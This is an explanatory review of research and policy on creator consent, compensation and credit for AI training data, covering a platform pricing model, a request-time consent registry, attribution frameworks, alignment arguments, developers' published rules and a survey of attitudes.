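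*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a picture platform. Customers can buy a picture from one of two creators or generate one with the platform's AI, which the platform has trained on the creators' pictures. One creator's work is better than the other's, and their styles lie at opposite ends of a line. Customers' tastes are spread evenly along the line, and a customer values a picture less the further its style is from her taste. An AI trained on both creators' work can match any taste exactly, and its quality equals a base level plus half of each creator's quality.

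The platform sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. Each creator has a cost of staying on the platform, and a creator who can't cover it leaves and takes her pictures out of the training data.

Luo and colleagues compare two regimes. Without compensation, creators who sell on the platform must allow training and earn only a percentage of their own sales. With compensation, each creator decides whether to allow training, and those who allow it split the same percentage of AI revenue equally.

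The table shows one of the paper's examples. The better creator's quality is 0.7, the other's is 0.4, the AI's base level is zero, and creators receive 30% of revenue. To make the results easier to read, the table is scaled to 1,000 customers, with a quality of 1 worth $100 to each customer.

| | Without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $35 | $62.50 |
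| Price of an AI picture | $55 | $55 |
| Pictures sold by the weaker creator | 49 | 0 |
| Pictures sold by the better creator | 349 | 75 |
| AI pictures sold | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $516 | $7,631 |
| Better creator's income | $3,675 | $9,038 |
| Platform's income | $42,892 | $38,894 |

The AI picture costs $55 in both regimes because its quality is 0.55, the average of 0.7 and 0.4, and the platform charges customers the full amount the picture is worth to them. The price of the creators' own pictures differs between the regimes.

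Without compensation, the weaker creator must cover $516 in costs from her sales, and she barely manages this at about $35 a picture. If the platform charged more, she would sell less and leave. The AI would then lose her training data, so its quality would fall and it would match some customers' tastes less easily. The platform therefore keeps the price of creators' pictures low enough for her to stay.

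With compensation, she receives half of 30% of the $50,875 in AI revenue, or $7,631, and stays on the platform even if nobody buys her pictures. The platform no longer has to protect her sales, so it raises the creators' price to $62.50. Her pictures are worth at most $40 to anyone, so her sales fall to zero. The better creator also loses most of her sales, but her share of the AI revenue more than makes up for the loss. If the AI's base level rose by 0.15, the AI would match the better creator's quality and take her remaining sales.

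In this example, compensating creators reduces the value customers get beyond what they pay from about $6,200 to about $280. The platform also earns less, so it would not compensate creators unless a law required it. Creators gain more than customers and the platform lose, because more customers get a picture that exactly matches their taste.

#### What the result depends on

The main assumption is that creators who leave take something valuable with them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fits renewable licences, or platforms that need a steady flow of new work, better than permanent rights. Adobe holds perpetual licences to its contributors' pictures, so it has less reason to protect their sales.

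The number of creators matters for the same reason. When there are only two, losing either one badly damages the AI. A stock library with hundreds of thousands of contributors would lose very little if Marta left, so it probably wouldn't keep prices down to retain her, with or without compensation. The model seems more relevant to a specialist platform with a few important suppliers.

The result also depends on how easily customers can get what they want from the AI. If prompting takes enough effort, the platform again does better by selling both creators' pictures. Equal sharing matters too, because if the platform paid creators according to how much they improved the AI, a creator whose work added very little might not earn enough to stay.

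For consent, the model's most important assumption is that its two creators care only about money. Both allow training, because a creator who refuses loses her share of the AI revenue without winning back any customers. Most of the Australian authors in the Macquarie survey said they would refuse training at any price, and the model leaves out such people. It therefore shows how payment could affect creators who would accept it, but not how many would use a right to refuse.

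Luo and colleagues point out that protecting creators' sales and protecting their income are different aims. Compensation works well for a photographer who mainly needs to pay the rent, but badly for one who wants people to choose her photographs. The second photographer's agreement to training would be weak evidence that she welcomed the change, because by the time she decides, the platform has already set prices at which refusing won't bring her customers back.

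### Conditions checked at each use

Hutiri and colleagues argue that consent to training is all or nothing. A rights holder who agrees has no direct way to control who uses the model, for how long or for what. The developer can also use the model's output to train a second model, after which it no longer needs the original work. Refusing, however, rules out uses the rights holder might have liked. This slightly overstates the problem, since a contract can set limits, as HarperCollins's did on the length of quotations, but the rights holder still has to trust the developer to keep to those limits.

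Their proposal, which Sony AI's researchers published in April 2026, moves the main decision to the moment when somebody makes a request. It would work like this:

1. A rights holder enters conditions in a database called the Consent Registry. They can set an end date, change the conditions or withdraw consent. Nobody may refer to a work or artist that isn't in the registry.
2. When a user types a request, one AI program picks out any particular work or person it mentions and what the user wants to do with them.
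3. A second program looks up the conditions and compares them with the request.
4. If the request meets every condition, the model generates the output, and the system records the use so that the rights holder can receive credit and payment. If it doesn't, the user gets an explanation and help with changing the request.

The conditions can also cover what happens afterwards, such as whether the user may post the result on Instagram.

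In the paper's example, a user asks for a song made from "Rolling in the Deep" with the voice of the musician Grimes. The system rejects the request because Grimes's conditions, taken from a real pilot project, allow people to use the voice only with their own original material. It would have rejected the request anyway, because the song isn't in the registry. A user who uploaded their own recording and lyrics could use the voice.

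These conditions match the wishes creators express in interviews more closely than any ordinary licence does. The designer who feared that a far-right group would use his style could rule that out and still allow other uses. The registry can also cover an artist's style or voice, but copyright is unlikely to protect these, so a developer might face no legal penalty for ignoring the registry. The check also adds work to every request, and a competitor without one could offer a cheaper and more permissive service.

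#### What the check can't undo

The check controls requests but does not change the trained model. If an illustrator withdraws her consent, the system can only stop people from asking for her style by name. A developer that had trained on her work without permission would still lack consent for that training if it added a registry later. Hutiri and colleagues accept that consent to training remains a separate decision.

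The check also works only when the user names an artist or work. Somebody who asks for "a ferry landing in fog" has named neither, so the system has nothing to check, even if Marta's photograph shaped the result. Hutiri and colleagues concede that nobody can give consent for a whole genre, and that well-known artists would probably gain the most. Most stock photographers would get nothing from a system that pays people when users ask for them by name.

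Several practical problems remain. Nobody has established how accurately the programs could check requests, and users would try to trick them. The people behind one song may set conflicting conditions, and somebody has to own and run the registry. It also matters who may fill in an entry, because if a label could enter conditions for a singer's recordings without asking her, the system would enforce the label's wishes, which might differ from hers. Sony owns one of the largest record companies and would presumably make many of the entries.

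### Credit that creators and developers negotiate

A framework from February 2026 looks at the output instead of the request. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, want language models to acknowledge the works they use, but don't think one method can suit everyone. A novelist may want payment, while an academic may give her papers away and want only citations. They therefore propose a negotiation in three steps:

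1. Identify a particular use, such as fact-checking or help with fiction, and the people it affects.
2. Negotiate what the credit should achieve.
3. Agree what counts as a use of somebody's work and how to detect it.

The last step is technically difficult. Software can look for similarities between an output and existing texts, but similarity doesn't prove that the model relied on them. Software can also try to estimate how much each work influenced the model, but some methods require training the model many times, and researchers dispute what the methods that need less computation measure. The simplest option is to credit every work in the training set, whether or not it affected a particular answer. That requires the developer to disclose the training set, which commercial developers seldom do.

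Wührl and colleagues imagine a writing assistant that combines these methods. Every author in the training set gets a fee and a public acknowledgement. If the assistant suggests a plot twist that closely resembles one in a novel, the user sees the source and its author gets a tiny payment, or a larger one if the user adopts the idea. The assistant could detect borrowings that the Sony system would miss, because the user doesn't have to name the novel first. But the author would learn about the use only afterwards, and could refuse it only if her side had negotiated that right.

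It therefore matters a lot who takes part in the negotiation. Wührl and colleagues describe an early example, a deal between the AI company ProRata and an organisation that represents 99% of the Danish news industry. ProRata's system looks up articles while answering, and the publishers control which articles it can use. On its website, ProRata promises content partners half of the revenue. Wührl and colleagues note that the deal may not represent individual journalists' interests. It makes a reporter's consent no clearer than an ordinary licence does, though it may provide better credit and accounting.

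### Whether aligning AI with human wishes includes creators

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and want. Developers often describe this aim broadly. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), for example, OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". One could argue that a developer with this aim should also count the wishes of the people whose work it trains on, because they contribute to the model, the model's output may compete with their work, and many have said clearly what they want.

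Few authors make this argument, and research on alignment mostly concerns the wishes of people other than creators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a method in which paid workers write and rank answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The paper lists the people a developer should consider as its own organisation, its customers, the end users and the broader population. A novelist whose books are in the training data would count as part of the broader population, but not separately as a contributor. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses whether developers should consider only the user or other people as well.

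*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes research that treats alignment as a matter of governance, in which the populations an AI system affects should have a legitimate say. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests regularly asking affected populations about their preferences, for example through votes. Creators are plainly among these populations. *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) comes closest to linking alignment with training data. It describes a community that supplies data and owns the resulting model, and argues that the community should choose the data because the data determines which opinions the model expresses. But this community contributes by choice, so the paper offers little guidance about a novelist who doesn't want their work used to train a model.

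#### Alignment concerns conduct

One objection is that alignment is about what a system does, not where its data came from. *Justice After Identity* (2026) defines alignment in the usual broad way, as making a system behave consistently with human intentions, preferences or values. A model trained on pirated novels might be honest, helpful and careful, just as a surgeon might operate well with stolen instruments.

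This seems right about the word, since it would be confusing to call a well-behaved model misaligned because of how a company obtained its books. But the argument about creators concerns the developer, which chose the books and says it wants to serve people's wishes. The distinction also fails when a user asks for a picture in a living illustrator's style, because whether the model produces one is part of its conduct.

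#### Wishes conflict

Another objection is that no developer could follow everyone's wishes. Some poets want to be in the training data and others are horrified by the idea, while users want a model trained on everything. *Justice After Identity* argues that preferences are relevant evidence but can't be the final standard, so settling conflicts requires a fair procedure.

Many of these conflicts, however, are easier to settle for training data than for a model's behaviour. A chatbot has to give some default answer to a question about abortion and can't please everyone, but a training set can include the willing poet's work and leave out the unwilling one's. Books with several authors are harder, and so is the conflict with users if a great many people refuse. Even so, disagreement among poets is a reason to ask each of them for consent.

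#### The public has interests too

The strongest reason not to give creators a veto is that other people also have interests in the model. A model trained on better data might help a patient understand a diagnosis or a student learn calculus. Readers, patients and students far outnumber novelists, and a developer that claims to serve everyone can't consider only the people who wrote its training data.

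But a developer could give great weight to a creator's wishes without letting the creator decide. It could, for example, override a refusal for an important medical use. It would then have to explain why the public needed that particular work and why it couldn't pay for a substitute from a willing creator. A general appeal to public benefit is also hard to reconcile with what members of the public say about training without consent.

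### Rules for models and practice with data

Some of the rules developers publish for their models' behavior mention creators. OpenAI's rules include one headed "Respect Creators and Their Rights", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. But apart from an overview and some commentary, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists of instructions to the model. A rule like this might stop a chatbot from printing a whole novel, but it doesn't specify whose permission OpenAI's staff need before they train a model on one.

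Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that when users' wishes conflict with third parties' wellbeing, the company's model, Claude, should act like a contractor who "builds what their clients want but won't violate safety codes". The constitution also says Claude should weigh the rule of law against other values, including access to information, creative work and the benefits of innovation.

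The companies' own conduct has been less careful. Anthropic's downloads from pirate libraries came before the 2026 constitution, so they didn't breach it, but the company still has something to explain. OpenAI lost a German case in which it argued that users were responsible for any infringement when their prompts produced song lyrics. Wührl and colleagues describe OpenAI's position as "fair use for me but not for thee" because its terms forbid other developers to train on its models' outputs.

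To their credit, both companies' crawlers obeyed a near-total ban in the university test of robots.txt, and both companies have signed licences or paid for books. But a developer that wanted to hold itself to the same standard as its model could publish an equally specific rule for data, stating whose refusals it follows and whether a licence must include the creator's agreement.

### What the public and AI practitioners say

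In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (November 2026), Loakman and Lin report a 2025 survey of 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry. They asked whether companies should be able to train on publicly available data, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". Of the public, 90% said no and 4% said yes. Of the practitioners, 64% said no and 31% said yes.

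Practitioners know better than most people how hard it is to trace millions of rights holders, which may explain part of the gap. Loakman and Lin point out that they also have more to gain, since easier access to data can help their research and careers. Even so, about twice as many practitioners opposed training without consent as supported it.

The percentages are rough. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site. Most were European, over half were millennials, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. Only about 24 practitioners said yes. The question also left out possible downsides, such as a weaker chatbot or a higher subscription price, which might have changed some people's answers.

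The question also didn't specify whose consent it meant. Loakman and Lin discuss the answers as views about copyright holders, but a respondent thinking of her own holiday videos may have meant the person who made them. The 90% could include people who would be satisfied with a licence from a stock library and people who would insist on asking the photographer.
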